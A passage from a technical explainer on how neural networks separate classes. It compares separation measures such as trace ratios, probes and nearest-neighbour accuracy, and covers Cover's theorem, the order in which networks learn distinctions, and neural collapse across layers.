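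Other papers, including *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?* (2024) and *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), define NC1 as Tr(W)/Tr(B) instead. This formula gives 0.5 for the first example. If the vertical variance grew from 0.25 to 100, Tr(WB⁺) would stay at 0.25 because the class means don't differ vertically, but Tr(W)/Tr(B) would rise to 100.25. NC1 values from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

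The formulas also differ in how they treat one badly separated pair. Suppose cats are centred at (1, 0.1), dogs at (1, −0.1) and ships at (−2, 0), again with a variance of 0.25 on each axis. Cats and dogs overlap almost completely. Tr(WB⁺) is 37.6, nearly all of it from the vertical direction, the only one that distinguishes cats from dogs. Tr(W)/Tr(B) is 0.25, which does not reveal the overlap. *Power law scaling for classification accuracy in physical neural networks* (2026) uses the Hotelling trace criterion, which divides the between-class scatter by the within-class scatter, so higher is better. The criterion rises from 4 in the two-class example to 8 here, because it mostly reflects how far the ships are from the cats and dogs.

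Tr(WB⁺) can also be misleadingly low. If the cats and dogs had exactly the same mean, B⁺ would leave out the vertical direction and the ratio would drop from 37.6 to 0.125. Real means never coincide exactly, but software treats very small values in B as zero, so it helps to check how many directions the program kept.

A measure for each pair of classes avoids this. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, define the class-distance normalised variance of two classes as

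V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²)

where Var is the average squared distance of a class's examples from its mean. It is 12.5 for cats and dogs and 0.06 for cats and ships, so it identifies the problem pair. It also needs no pseudo-inverse, which *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse* (2022) describes as expensive for large models. Its weakness is that it counts spread in every direction, including those that don't matter for telling the classes apart.

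### Neighbours, silhouettes and probes

Some measures use individual examples instead of class means. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of examples whose class matches the most common class among their nearest neighbours in the layer. The neighbourhood hit is similar, but Rauber and colleagues computed it from the plot.

An example's silhouette is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the rest of its own class and b is its average distance to the closest other class. It ranges from −1 to 1. If one class has examples at 0 and 1 on a line and another has examples at 5 and 6, the example at 0 has a = 1 and b = 5.5, so its silhouette is 0.82.

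A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of a frozen layer, and its accuracy on new examples measures how well that layer separates the classes. A probe can perform better on a later layer because that layer arranges the information so that a flat boundary can use it. Hoyt and Owen note from earlier work that a later layer can't contain more information about the input than the one before it.

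Two artificial datasets show how far these measures can disagree. In the first, the classes are concentric rings with radii of 1 and 3, each with 100 evenly spaced points. In the second, one unit outputs 1 for one class and −1 for the other, while 500 other units output random noise with a variance of 1. The values for the second dataset apply when there are many examples.

| Measure | Two rings | One useful unit among 501 |
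| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 100% | slightly above 50% |
| Linear-probe accuracy | about 50% | 100% |
| Average silhouette | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Class-distance normalised variance | infinite | 125 |
| Trace ratio | 0 | 0 |

In the first dataset, the two classes form concentric rings. Each point's nearest neighbours are on its own ring, but no straight line separates the rings. The best line classifies about 70% of the points correctly, and logistic regression, the usual probe, does no better than guessing because the two classes have the same mean. In the second dataset, only one of the 501 units carries information about the class, and a probe can put all its weight on that unit. Nearest neighbours depend on all 501 units, and the noise contributes about 1,000 to the squared distance between two examples, compared with 4 from a difference in class.

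The trace ratio is zero in both cases, but only the second case has perfect separation. For the rings, B is zero because the means coincide. If 100 points were placed at random on each ring, the means would differ slightly by chance and the ratio would be around 100.

Rescaling a single hidden unit can transform a plot of the layer, and it also affects the measures differently. It can change every example's nearest neighbours, but a linear probe can compensate by adjusting that unit's weight. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse* (2022) shows that, under an assumption about the pseudo-inverse, linear maps leave the trace ratio approximately unchanged.

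The measure in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) stays exactly the same under any linear map that loses no information. It uses a flat boundary that has every example of a target class on one side, with as few other examples as possible on that side. The score is 1 minus the ratio of these other examples to examples in the target class. If the inner ring is the target, about 60 of the 100 outer points fall on its side, so the score is about 0.4. If the outer ring is the target, every inner point falls on its side, so the score is 0.

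This measure shows which of two classes is harder to isolate, which symmetric measures can't do. But since the boundary must keep every target example, a single mislabelled image can ruin the score. Finding the best boundary is also hard in a real network. For a vision transformer, Wei and colleagues used a search that gives a lower bound, so a result of 1 proves the class is separable, while a lower result may only mean the search failed.

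### Comparisons on real data and with human judgement

On real images the measures agree more often than these examples suggest. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, reduced the pixels of MNIST digits to five principal components, used each measure to rank the 45 pairs of digits by how poorly they were separated, and compared the rankings with how often a simple classifier confused each pair. The rank correlation was 0.86 for a nearest-neighbour measure, 0.83 for the error of a linear probe and 0.74 for the Fisher ratio, which is the reciprocal of the class-distance normalised variance.

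The differences were larger when Majhi followed a ResNet-20 through training on CIFAR-10. He made 12,375 comparisons between successive checkpoints, covering five training runs, five stages of the network and all 45 pairs of classes. The nearest-neighbour measure changed significantly in 3,456 of them, and 85% of those changes were towards better separation. Measures based on class means showed 9,448 significant changes, over a third of them towards worse separation. Majhi's explanation is that class means can drift without changing how much the classes overlap. The measures based on class means detect real drift, but the nearest-neighbour measure is better for finding when classes stop overlapping.

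Majhi's own measure grows a ball around every example and records the shape of the region where the balls of two classes overlap. His first version did not adjust for scale. It showed 1,125 significant changes in the first epoch, all towards more overlap, because the activations had spread out and the overlap regions had grown with them. Any measure in units of distance can fail this way. After he divided by the range of distances in the data, 485 of the 687 significant changes in that epoch were towards less overlap. He also concedes that counting neighbours works as well as his method for ranking pairs of classes and for identifying when they separate.

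Measures based on neighbours also tend to predict human judgements of scatterplots better than measures based on class centres. Sedlmair and Aupetit (2015), in *Data-driven Evaluation of Visual Quality Measures*, tested 15 separation measures against 828 human judgements of coloured scatterplots. Aupetit and Sedlmair (2016), in *SepMe*, then tested 2,002 new measures based on neighbours. More than half predicted the judgements better than the best earlier measure, which counts the dots that lie closer to their own class's centre than to any other class's centre. The best new measure was the average share of a dot's neighbours that belong to its class. These studies show which measure best predicts what people see in a plot, but the plot may still misrepresent the layer.

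### Why separation is cheap in many dimensions

If a layer has enough units, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of examples, including groups chosen at random. Thomas Cover worked out how many in 1965. His theorem applies to points in general position, which for points in a plane means that no three lie on a line, and in n dimensions means that no n + 1 lie on one flat boundary. For N such points, the number of ways of labelling them with two classes that a flat boundary can separate is

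2 Σₖ (N−1 choose k), summed from k = 0 to n

*Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the same formula as an upper limit for any set of points. When N is at most n + 1, the sum equals 2ᴺ, the number of possible labellings. Three points in a plane have eight labellings, and a line can separate the classes in all of them. Four points have 16, and a line can separate the classes in 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the remaining two labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

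*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains the counting argument, which adds one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can also pass through the new point, tilting it slightly either way gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the existing labels determine the new point's label.

In a layer of 512 units, a linear boundary can separate any labelling of 513 points and almost any labelling of 900. It can separate exactly half the labellings of 1,026 points and about 1% of those of 1,100. A perfect linear split of a few hundred examples in such a layer is therefore no evidence that the network has learned anything.

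Random points are almost always in general position, but real activations may not be. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the theorem to data concentrated on low-dimensional sets. The number of examples beyond which most labellings are inseparable then depends on how many dimensions the data span, not on the number of units. If the activations of 512 units all lie in a 20-dimensional subspace, that number is about 40 instead of about 1,000.

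Manifold capacity applies the same idea to whole classes. Each class is a cloud of points, and every point in a cloud must get the same label. The capacity is the number of clouds per dimension at which a flat boundary can produce half of all such labellings. It is about 2 if each cloud has shrunk to a point, and about 2/50, or 0.04, if each consists of 50 unrelated points. In 512 dimensions, those capacities correspond to about 1,000 classes and 20 classes. Ten classes are too few to reach capacity in a layer that size, so researchers project the activations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions until half the labellings fail. The result depends on the size, shape and arrangement of the classes, but doesn't show which pair is poorly separated.

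### How a view can find classes in noise

Using the class labels to choose a projection can produce clean clusters even when the data has no class structure. Suppose 512 units output independent noise with a variance of 1, and a researcher randomly assigns 100 examples to two classes of 50. The two class means will differ by chance, typically by √(2 × 512/50), or about 4.5. Along the line through the means, each class has a standard deviation of about 1, so a projection onto that line shows two well-separated clusters. With 5,000 examples per class, the typical difference between the means shrinks to 0.45 and the clusters merge.

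The trace ratio is misleading in the same way, because B⁺ restricts it to the direction in which the class means differ. For this noise it is about 0.2, slightly better than the 0.25 for the separated classes in the first example. The class-distance normalised variance is about 25, which correctly indicates no separation, because it counts the spread in all 512 directions.

The simplest control is to choose the projection, or train the probe, on some examples and then plot or score others. The two noise clusters would then overlap. Both sets should also come from images the network was not trained on if the goal is to measure how well it separates new images. The linear probe that Hoyt and Owen trained on layer 18 of their CIFAR-10 network already classified the training images almost perfectly, but such probes' accuracy on test images kept rising until layer 30. Galanti and colleagues prove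 that tight classes in the training data should remain tight in new data, given enough examples per class and some further conditions. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that this did not hold on the test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10.

A second control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of view. If k of 199 shuffles separate the classes at least as well as the true labels do, the p-value is (1 + k)/200, so the smallest possible value is 0.005. Ten classes give 45 pairs to test, and about two would pass at the 5% level by chance, so the threshold needs adjusting.

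Passing this test doesn't show that training caused the separation. In Majhi's untrained networks, between 34 and 40 of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes already passed, because the images themselves differ. Passing also doesn't show that the network has learned anything general. Majhi trained another network on randomly relabelled images until it had memorised 99.99% of the labels. When he measured separation on the training images, all 45 pairs of made-up classes passed in the network's last stage, but its accuracy on the true test labels was 10%, no better than guessing.

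A claim about a training method, rather than a single network, also requires several training runs with different random seeds. Testing on ten thousand images measures one network precisely but doesn't show how much results vary between runs. If two methods were equally good, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that one of them beat the other in every one of five paired runs.

### Which measure to put beside which plot

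The measure should test what readers are likely to conclude from the plot, using the layer's full activations rather than the plotted coordinates.

| Plot | Measure to report with it | What it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax triangle or other view of the outputs | Test accuracy and a table of confusions | Small movements across a decision boundary that the eye misses |
| PCA or grand tour of a hidden layer | Class-distance normalised variance for each pair, and held-out probe accuracy | Separate classes that overlap in the view |
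| View chosen with the labels | Held-out probe accuracy, with shuffled labels for comparison | Clusters that arise by chance |
| t-SNE or UMAP | Nearest-neighbour accuracy in the layer, and neighbourhood preservation | False gaps and misplaced dots |
| Decision regions | The share of dots whose background matches the network's actual prediction | Errors made by the decoder |

For an animation of training, the researcher should compute the measure on the same examples at every checkpoint, starting with the untrained network. The trace ratio is a suitable measure of how much classes shrink late in training, as long as there are many more examples per class than units.

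Probe accuracy is most useful for layers before the penultimate one. The network's output layer is already a linear classifier on the penultimate layer, so probe accuracy there largely repeats the test accuracy. Across 96 networks, Majhi could predict test accuracy almost perfectly from a set of standard measures, mainly because the set included probe accuracy.

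## In what order do networks learn to tell classes apart?

Measuring the separation between every pair of classes at every checkpoint shows when a network learns to tell each pair apart. Networks usually separate broad groups before finer ones. For example, an image classifier tends to distinguish animals from vehicles before it distinguishes cats from dogs. This pattern is called progressive differentiation, and psychologists have long argued that children's concepts develop the same way.

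### Why strong distinctions come first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived this order mathematically for a very simple network. The network receives an item and has to output its properties. Their smallest dataset has four items (a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another (they can move), and the two plants share a third (they have roots). Each item also has one property of its own. For example, only the canary can fly.

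The network has two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single layer could compute the same functions, but two layers learn differently.

A singular value decomposition splits the table of items and properties into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the properties, and its singular value s gives its strength. For the four items, the relative strengths work out as follows:

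| Mode | Contrast between items | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What all four share | none | 2.65 |
| Animals and plants | canary and salmon against oak and rose | 1.73 |
| Bird and fish | canary against salmon | 1 |
| Tree and flower | oak against rose | 1 |

When training starts from small random weights, the network learns each mode almost independently of the others. If a is the strength the network has given a mode so far, then

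τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other layer, which are still tiny. It speeds up as both layers grow, then slows again as a approaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve that starts at a₀:

a(t) = s·exp(2st/τ) / (exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

The time a mode takes to rise from a small strength ε to within ε of s is about (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

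Suppose two modes have strengths of 4 and 1, and both start at 0.0001. By time 2τ, the network has learned 99.5% of the strong mode and only 0.5% of the weak one. Learning takes about 2.6τ in total for the strong mode and about 9.2τ for the weak one. The factor 1/s alone would make the weak mode four times slower, but the logarithm reduces the ratio to about 3.5.

In a network with a single layer of weights, every mode that starts at zero follows s(1 − exp(−t/τ)), so all modes reach half their strength at the same time. Saxe and colleagues conclude that progressive differentiation depends on depth. However, they assume uncorrelated inputs, and images don't meet that assumption. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues analysed linear regression and showed that even a single-layer model corrects its largest errors first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. In image classifiers, depth may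 therefore sharpen an order that the pixels would produce anyway.

### A plot that branches

The theory also predicts the position of each item's dot. Apart from an arbitrary rotation, an item's coordinate along a mode in the hidden layer is √a times the item's entry in that mode's pattern. At the start every a is close to zero, so all the dots are at nearly the same point. When the animal–plant mode grows, the dots split into two groups. The canary and the salmon stay together until the bird–fish mode grows, because the squared distance between them is twice that mode's a.

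Saxe and colleagues calculated these positions for a larger dataset and drew them with multidimensional scaling. In the plot, a single trunk splits into branches and then into twigs, one for each item. It closely resembles Rogers and McClelland's older plot of a simulated nonlinear network, in which animals separated from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items from one another.

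The larger dataset is modelled on evolution. A coin flip sets each property's sign at the root of a family tree, and the property passes down the tree with a small chance of changing sign on each branch. Items with a more recent common ancestor therefore share more properties. With eight items, two branches at every fork and a 10% chance of change, the first fork has a strength of 1.19, the next two have 0.91 and the last four have 0.60. The network should take about twice as long to learn the finest distinctions as the broadest.

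Between these stages, the network makes mistakes that aren't in the training data. For a while it predicts more and more strongly that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet what separates fish from birds. This prediction weakens once the bird–fish mode grows.

In this theory, the network learns the strongest distinctions first, and broad distinctions are strongest only in certain kinds of data. Suppose the canary and the salmon have a similarity of −0.5 because they differ on most properties, the oak and the rose have the same similarity for the same reason, and animals have a similarity of zero to plants. The fine distinctions are then about 1.7 times as strong as the broad one, so the network learns them first. Saxe and colleagues use data of this kind to explain why people often learn names like "bird" before "animal".

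### Broad groups in image classifiers

ImageNet takes its class names from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Classifiers normally learn from the class labels alone, without the hierarchy. Alsallakh and colleagues looked for signs of the hierarchy in the confusion matrices of trained networks, which count how often a network mistakes each class for each of the others. When they reordered the 1,000 rows and columns so that similar classes were adjacent, two blocks, one of natural objects and one of artefacts, contained more than 98% of the mistakes. If the mistakes were random and the blocks were the same size, only about half would fall inside them.

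They also drew the average response of every unit to every class. To find the units that best identify a group, they took each unit's lower-quartile response to images in the group and divided it by its upper-quartile response to all other images. In an early layer of GoogLeNet, no unit responded specifically to wheeled vehicles. Some units in a later layer did, although a few of these also responded strongly to mammals, because the two groups share certain poses.

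Alsallakh and colleagues then trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, and drew its confusion matrix after each epoch. The major blocks were visible after the first epoch, and after the second they were sharper and had begun to divide into subgroups. Average responses in early layers settled within about two epochs, while those in deeper layers kept changing for longer.

Accuracy figures can exaggerate this pattern. A network that picks the right class also picks the right group, so group accuracy can never be lower than class accuracy. If a network classifies 20% of images correctly and guesses at random on the rest, it will pick the right one of two equal groups about 60% of the time. A fair test would compare natural groups with random groups of the same size. The blocks in the confusion matrix are better evidence, because they show which classes the network mistakes for each other.

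More recent work finds the same order. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that classifiers come close to their maximum accuracy on broad groups in the early epochs and learn the specific classes later. Random guessing on the harder images would not produce such high group accuracy. In the last phase of training, the hierarchy fades from the penultimate layer as the class means become equally spaced. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) used UMAP plots to follow Inception-v1 through training on ImageNet. Dogs formed a cluster partway through, and finer groups appeared later. UMAP can show gaps that are not in the data, but the plots are a useful independent check because they measure similarity using the loss instead of distances between hidden-layer activations.

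Alsallakh and colleagues used what they had seen to redesign AlexNet. They attached extra outputs to its convolutional layers and trained each one to recognise groups of classes, with three broad groups at the first layer and more at each later layer. They removed the extra outputs after training. The redesigned network's best guess was wrong for 34.3% of images, down from 42.6%, and its five best guesses were all wrong for 13.0%, down from 19.6%.

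They attribute the whole improvement to the hierarchy, but the extra outputs also send an error signal directly to the early layers, which may help however the classes are grouped. Training a network with the same extra outputs but random groups of classes would show how much of the gain comes from the hierarchy.

*HCL-FF* (2026) applied a similar idea to networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm, which gives each layer its own goal instead of passing errors back from the output. When the early layers had broad groups as targets, they separated those groups well but the specific classes poorly. In two rival methods that used the specific classes as targets from the start, the early layers did better on those classes but worse on the broad groups. What an early layer separates therefore depends partly on its targets as well as on the images.

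### Do different networks learn in the same order?

A single training run can't show whether the order in which a network learns comes from the data or from chance. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) trained many networks on the same images and recorded, at each epoch, the share of networks that classified each image correctly. After the first few epochs of training on ImageNet, 27 ResNet-50 networks usually either all classified a given image correctly or all got it wrong. If the networks had each been right about 60% of images and made independent mistakes, all 27 would have been right about only one image in a million.

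To compare the full order in which networks learn images, Hacohen and colleagues gave each image an accessibility score, the share of networks that classify it correctly, averaged over all epochs. Images that the networks learn early therefore get high scores. The scores from two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet, and 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the much weaker AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then learned others.

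These correlations compare averages over many networks, and averaging cancels out much of the variation between runs. If that variation is independent, a correlation of 0.99 between averages of 13 networks implies about 0.88 between two single networks. This is still high, but many images could change places in the order from one network to another.

Several controls show that the agreement is not automatic:

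- Networks trained on artificial striped patches, in 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and orientation, did not share an order until late in training, when they partly agreed on the test images.
- Networks trained to distinguish points from two heavily overlapping bell-shaped clouds learned them in unrelated orders.
- Networks that memorised randomly assigned labels also did so in different orders.
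- AdaBoost, a method that adds up many simple classifiers, learned CIFAR-10 in an order that had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the neural networks.

The order therefore comes from the combination of natural data and the way neural networks learn. Hacohen and colleagues leave open what makes an image easy, and note that the same image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. Their result is about single images, so it is compatible with broad groups separating first but doesn't prove it.

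Easy images may be the ones that a simple rule can classify. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) compared networks during training with the best linear classifier for the same task. They measured how much information a network's predictions give about the correct labels, and how much of that information the linear classifier's predictions do not already give. Early in training, the linear classifier's predictions gave almost all of the same information, so a linear rule could explain nearly all of what the network had learned. The network later learned more than a linear rule could explain, but kept what it had learned earlier.

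Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks to distinguish animals from objects in CIFAR-10. They also trained networks to distinguish the first five classes (aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) from the last five (dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks), so that both groups contained animals and vehicles. Even on this second task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the labels at the end of the first phase. A random classifier that was just as informative would have accounted for 31%. Networks thus begin with simple rules even when the groups are unnatural. This suggests that broad groups come first in ordinary image classification because simple rules can separate them, though they tested only tasks with two classes.

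The details of the learning order vary between runs. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) trained a ResNet-50 twice with the images in different orders, and the patterns of confusion after one epoch partly differed. In *Why Does It Look There?* (2026), changing the order of the images led a network to separate the digits 2 and 7 by different visual features, and to mistake more 7s for 2s. Each comparison covers only two runs. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) compared two language models trained on different blends of text. Both learned the examples in broadly the same sequence, but the positions of individual examples differed, especially late in training.

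### Why does one class come late?

When a plot shows one class separating long after the others, possible causes include too few examples of that class, its close resemblance to another class, and unlucky starting weights.

The theory of Saxe and colleagues suggests that the first two causes will be hard to tell apart. They consider a category of Kₒ items with K_f typical features, hidden in a dataset of Nₒ items and N_f features. Each typical feature occurs with probability p in the category and q elsewhere. How well the network can learn the category depends only on its coherence:

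C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

A category with 40 items and 40 typical features has the same coherence as one with 20 items and 80 features. In this model, a shortage of examples and a shortage of distinguishing features have the same effect, so the timing alone can't show which one delayed a class.

More data can also change which features a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a good rule must shorten the description of the labels by more bits than it takes to describe the rule. If a complicated rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simple one but saves a tenth of a bit per example, it gives a shorter total description only after 10,000 examples. In the paper's experiments, networks moved from simple features to complex ones as the training set grew, in the order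 the theory predicts. A network may therefore learn a rare class late, or never learn it properly, if that class needs a complicated rule.

A network can learn to separate two classes without delay even if the difference between them is small. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments by Shah and colleagues in which networks could separate the classes using either of two features. The first feature required one threshold and the second required two. The networks tended to use the first even when it left a smaller gap between the classes. Two classes that look far apart in a plot may still separate late if only a complicated rule can distinguish them.

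Chance matters less in the two-layer theory, because the time a mode takes to learn depends on its starting strength a₀ only through a logarithm. Suppose two modes have strengths of 1 and 0.9. If both start at 0.0001, the stronger one reaches half its strength first, at 4.6τ compared with 5.1τ. If the stronger one starts at 0.00001 instead, it takes 5.8τ and comes second. With strengths of 4 and 1, the stronger mode would have to start about 250 billion times weaker than the other to come second. Chance can therefore determine which mode is learned first when their strengths are nearly equal, but hardly ever when they are very unequal. Real classifiers are nonlinear and may start with larger weights, so this is only a guide.

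To test for luck, a researcher can repeat the training run with new starting weights. If chance alone determined the order of ten classes, a second run would have the same two classes last only one time in 45. To test for a shortage of examples, the researcher can cut a class that the network learns early to the size of the late one and see whether it becomes late too. Sometimes the class counts are enough to rule out a shortage. The digits 1 and 7, which came last in Li, Zhao and Scheidegger's network, are the two most common digits in MNIST's training set. To test for resemblance, the researcher can remove the class most similar to the late one and train again. If the late class now separates early, the removed class was delaying it.

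A plot can suggest which of these experiments to try first. However, dots that stay on the edge between two corners of a softmax view could mean either that the two classes look alike or that one of them is rare, because a network may assign examples of a rare class to the most similar common class. Plotting several runs with a fixed projection of the softmax outputs can show whether the same class is learned late in every run.

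A plot of a hidden layer can also make broad groups appear to separate first. A network fully trained on the eight items in the family tree has learned seven distinctions, but a two-dimensional PCA plot shows only the two strongest directions. The two items in each of the four closest pairs therefore land on the same spot, as if the network had not learned to tell them apart.

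## How far does class separation go, and in which layers does it happen?

A network can classify every training image correctly long before training ends. The loss is still above zero, so gradient descent keeps changing the weights. For example, an image given a probability of 0.9 for its correct class contributes 0.105 to the loss, and raising that probability to 0.999 cuts the contribution to 0.001. During this extra training, the classes continue to separate in the penultimate layer and approach a very regular arrangement called neural collapse.

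### What happens after the last training error

Papyan and colleagues call the period after the training error reaches zero the terminal phase of training. In practice they counted it from 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% for ImageNet, because some datasets contain wrong labels that a network may never fit. They trained three kinds of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from MNIST to ImageNet, with equal numbers of examples in each class. Counting every learning rate they tried, this came to 480 networks, each trained for 300 or 350 epochs. Four things happened in the terminal phase:

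1. The representations of each class shrank towards the class mean. The trace ratio, which compares the scatter within classes to the scatter between them, kept falling long after the last error had gone.
2. The class means moved to equal distances from the overall mean, and every pair of them formed the same angle.
3. The output layer has one vector of weights for each class, and these vectors lined up with the class means.
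4. The network's predictions came to match a simpler rule, which picks the class with the nearest mean.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the other two if the output layer is the best possible one for the representations it receives.

The size of the angle follows from the symmetry. Let m₁, …, m_K be the class means after subtracting the overall mean. If the classes are equally common, these vectors add up to zero. Suppose each has length r and every pair has cosine c. Then

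0 = ‖m₁ + … + m_K‖² = Kr² + K(K − 1)r²c

because K of the products pair a mean with itself and K(K − 1) pair it with another. Dividing by Kr² gives c = −1/(K − 1). For ten classes that is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees. Three classes form a triangle with angles of 120 degrees at its centre, and with a thousand classes the angle is barely above 90. No arrangement can put every pair further apart, since the squared length of a sum is never negative and the average cosine between K directions therefore can't fall below −1/(K − 1).

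### Why this arrangement minimises the loss

The usual explanation is the unconstrained-features model, which Mixon and others proposed in 2020. It assumes that the earlier layers are flexible enough to produce any vector for any training image, so gradient descent can set each penultimate-layer vector h freely. The model minimises the softmax loss plus a penalty on the squared lengths of these vectors and of the output layer's weight vectors, w₁ to w_K. The penalty stands in for weight decay, which discourages large weights in ordinary training. For equally common classes, and leaving out the biases, the argument goes roughly as follows:

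1. Hold the output weights fixed. Each example of a class then has the same problem to solve, which is to find the h with the lowest loss plus penalty. This problem is strictly convex, so it has only one solution, and all the examples of class k end up at the same vector hₖ.
2. The loss for class k depends on its leads over the other classes, (wₖ − wⱼ)·hₖ. Each increase in a lead lowers the loss by less than the one before. For a given average lead, the loss is therefore lowest when all the leads are equal.
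3. The penalty limits the lengths of the vectors. Within that limit, the average lead is largest when each hₖ is the same multiple of wₖ − w̄, where w̄ is the average weight vector.
4. The leads can all be equal under that condition only if the vectors wₖ − w̄ have equal lengths and form equal angles.

According to *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026), researchers have proved collapse is the model's only global minimum for both softmax loss and squared error, and have extended parts of the theory to wide networks, ResNets and transformers. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the theory, also covers models based on local elasticity, in which training on one example changes the output most for similar examples.

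The unconstrained-features model leaves out the images, so it predicts the same collapse even if the labels are random. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites experiments in which this happened, and concludes that collapse can't indicate whether a network generalises. The model also describes the end state of training without predicting when training reaches it, and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* describes the onset of collapse as poorly understood. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, seems to affect it, as *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) argues.

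### Does collapse always happen?

Hoyt and Owen did not always see collapse in their projections of image classifiers. Instead of tight round clusters, they often found ellipsoids that stretched from a corner of the arrangement towards the origin. In the last layers before the softmax of their CIFAR-10 network, most pairs of classes were nearly at right angles, which they consider mostly consistent with collapse. (A plot could hardly distinguish 90 degrees from 96.)

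Collapse is a limit that networks approach during training, and Hoyt and Owen looked at only one finished set of weights per network, so their plots can't show whether the ellipsoids were still shrinking. The shrinking can also be slow or incomplete. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran trained networks on five datasets for 80,000 steps. The training images collapsed in most cases, but some networks, including VGG on CIFAR-10, kept a noticeable spread within classes even though their loss was almost zero. The choice of measure may partly explain the difference from Papyan and colleagues' results, because Hui and colleagues used Tr(W)/Tr(B) instead of the trace ratio.

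They object mainly that most research on collapse covers only training images. They define two versions of collapse for new images. In the strong version, every new image lands exactly on the point for its correct class. This can't be a general property of training, because a network trained on ten images would then have learned to classify everything as well as possible. In the weak version, every new image lands on one of the K points, but possibly the wrong one. Neither version occurred in their experiments. When they increased the CIFAR-10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the test images became more tightly grouped and the training images less so. They conclude that collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon.

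This is consistent with Galanti, György and Hutter's proof that, given enough examples per class, tight classes stay tight on new data. Hui and colleagues use "collapse" only when the spread within a class shrinks to zero as training continues on a fixed number of examples. With a large training set, test images can therefore be tightly grouped without collapsing in this sense.

Papyan and colleagues argued that the terminal phase improves generalisation. In their results, test accuracy rose between the first epoch without training errors and the last epoch in 18 of 21 combinations of dataset and network, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. However, it fell in two of the three ImageNet networks, by 2.7 points for DenseNet. They chose each learning rate for its test accuracy at the last epoch, which biases the comparison in that epoch's favour. Collapse may not have caused the gains,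 since other things also change during the extra training.

Unequal class sizes change the geometry. Step 1 of the argument above still works, so each class can shrink to a point. But the loss counts a common class more often than a rare one, so larger leads for the common classes reduce it more. Fang and others (2021) found that in an extreme case, which they call minority collapse, the output layer's weight vectors for the rare classes merge. If two classes have the same weights, their logits can differ only by a constant, and the network can't use the image to choose between them. Results from balanced benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 therefore don't carry over directly to most real datasets.

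*Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends the idea from classification to networks that predict quantities, and reports a form of collapse across several layers, not only the last. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) examines how the activations of different units correlate within each class. As the representations shrink towards their class means, these correlations become more variable within a class, and their averages for different classes move further apart. Correlations don't depend on scale, so they can keep changing even when the spread within a class has become tiny.

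### The same factor at every layer

Papyan and colleagues measured only the last hidden layer. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured the trace ratio at every layer and found a simple pattern. If D₀ is the ratio for the raw images and D_l is the ratio after l layers, then in a well-trained network

D_l ≈ ρˡD₀

where ρ is a constant below 1. Each layer therefore lowers the ratio by the same factor. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, ρ was 0.818, so the ratio halved about every three and a half layers. The 19 layers before the output together reduce it to 0.818¹⁹, or about 2% of its starting value.

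He and Su checked the law by correlating the logarithm of D_l with l. In nine networks with different depths and optimisers, the correlations were between −0.997 and −1. Correlations of this kind are nearly always strong, so small differences matter. If the first four of a network's eight layers each lowered ln D twice as much as the last four, the correlation would still be −0.986. He and Su's values are closer to −1 than that, but for most experiments they tried five or seven learning rates and kept the network that fitted the law best. In a separate comparison, the law appeared at three different learning rates.

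The standard experiment used 1,000 images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels and layers of 100 units. With so few examples, chance differences between the class means lower the trace ratio, but pure noise would still give a ratio of about 100 here. The last hidden layer of the 20-layer network had a ratio below 2 by about epoch 100, so the separation was real.

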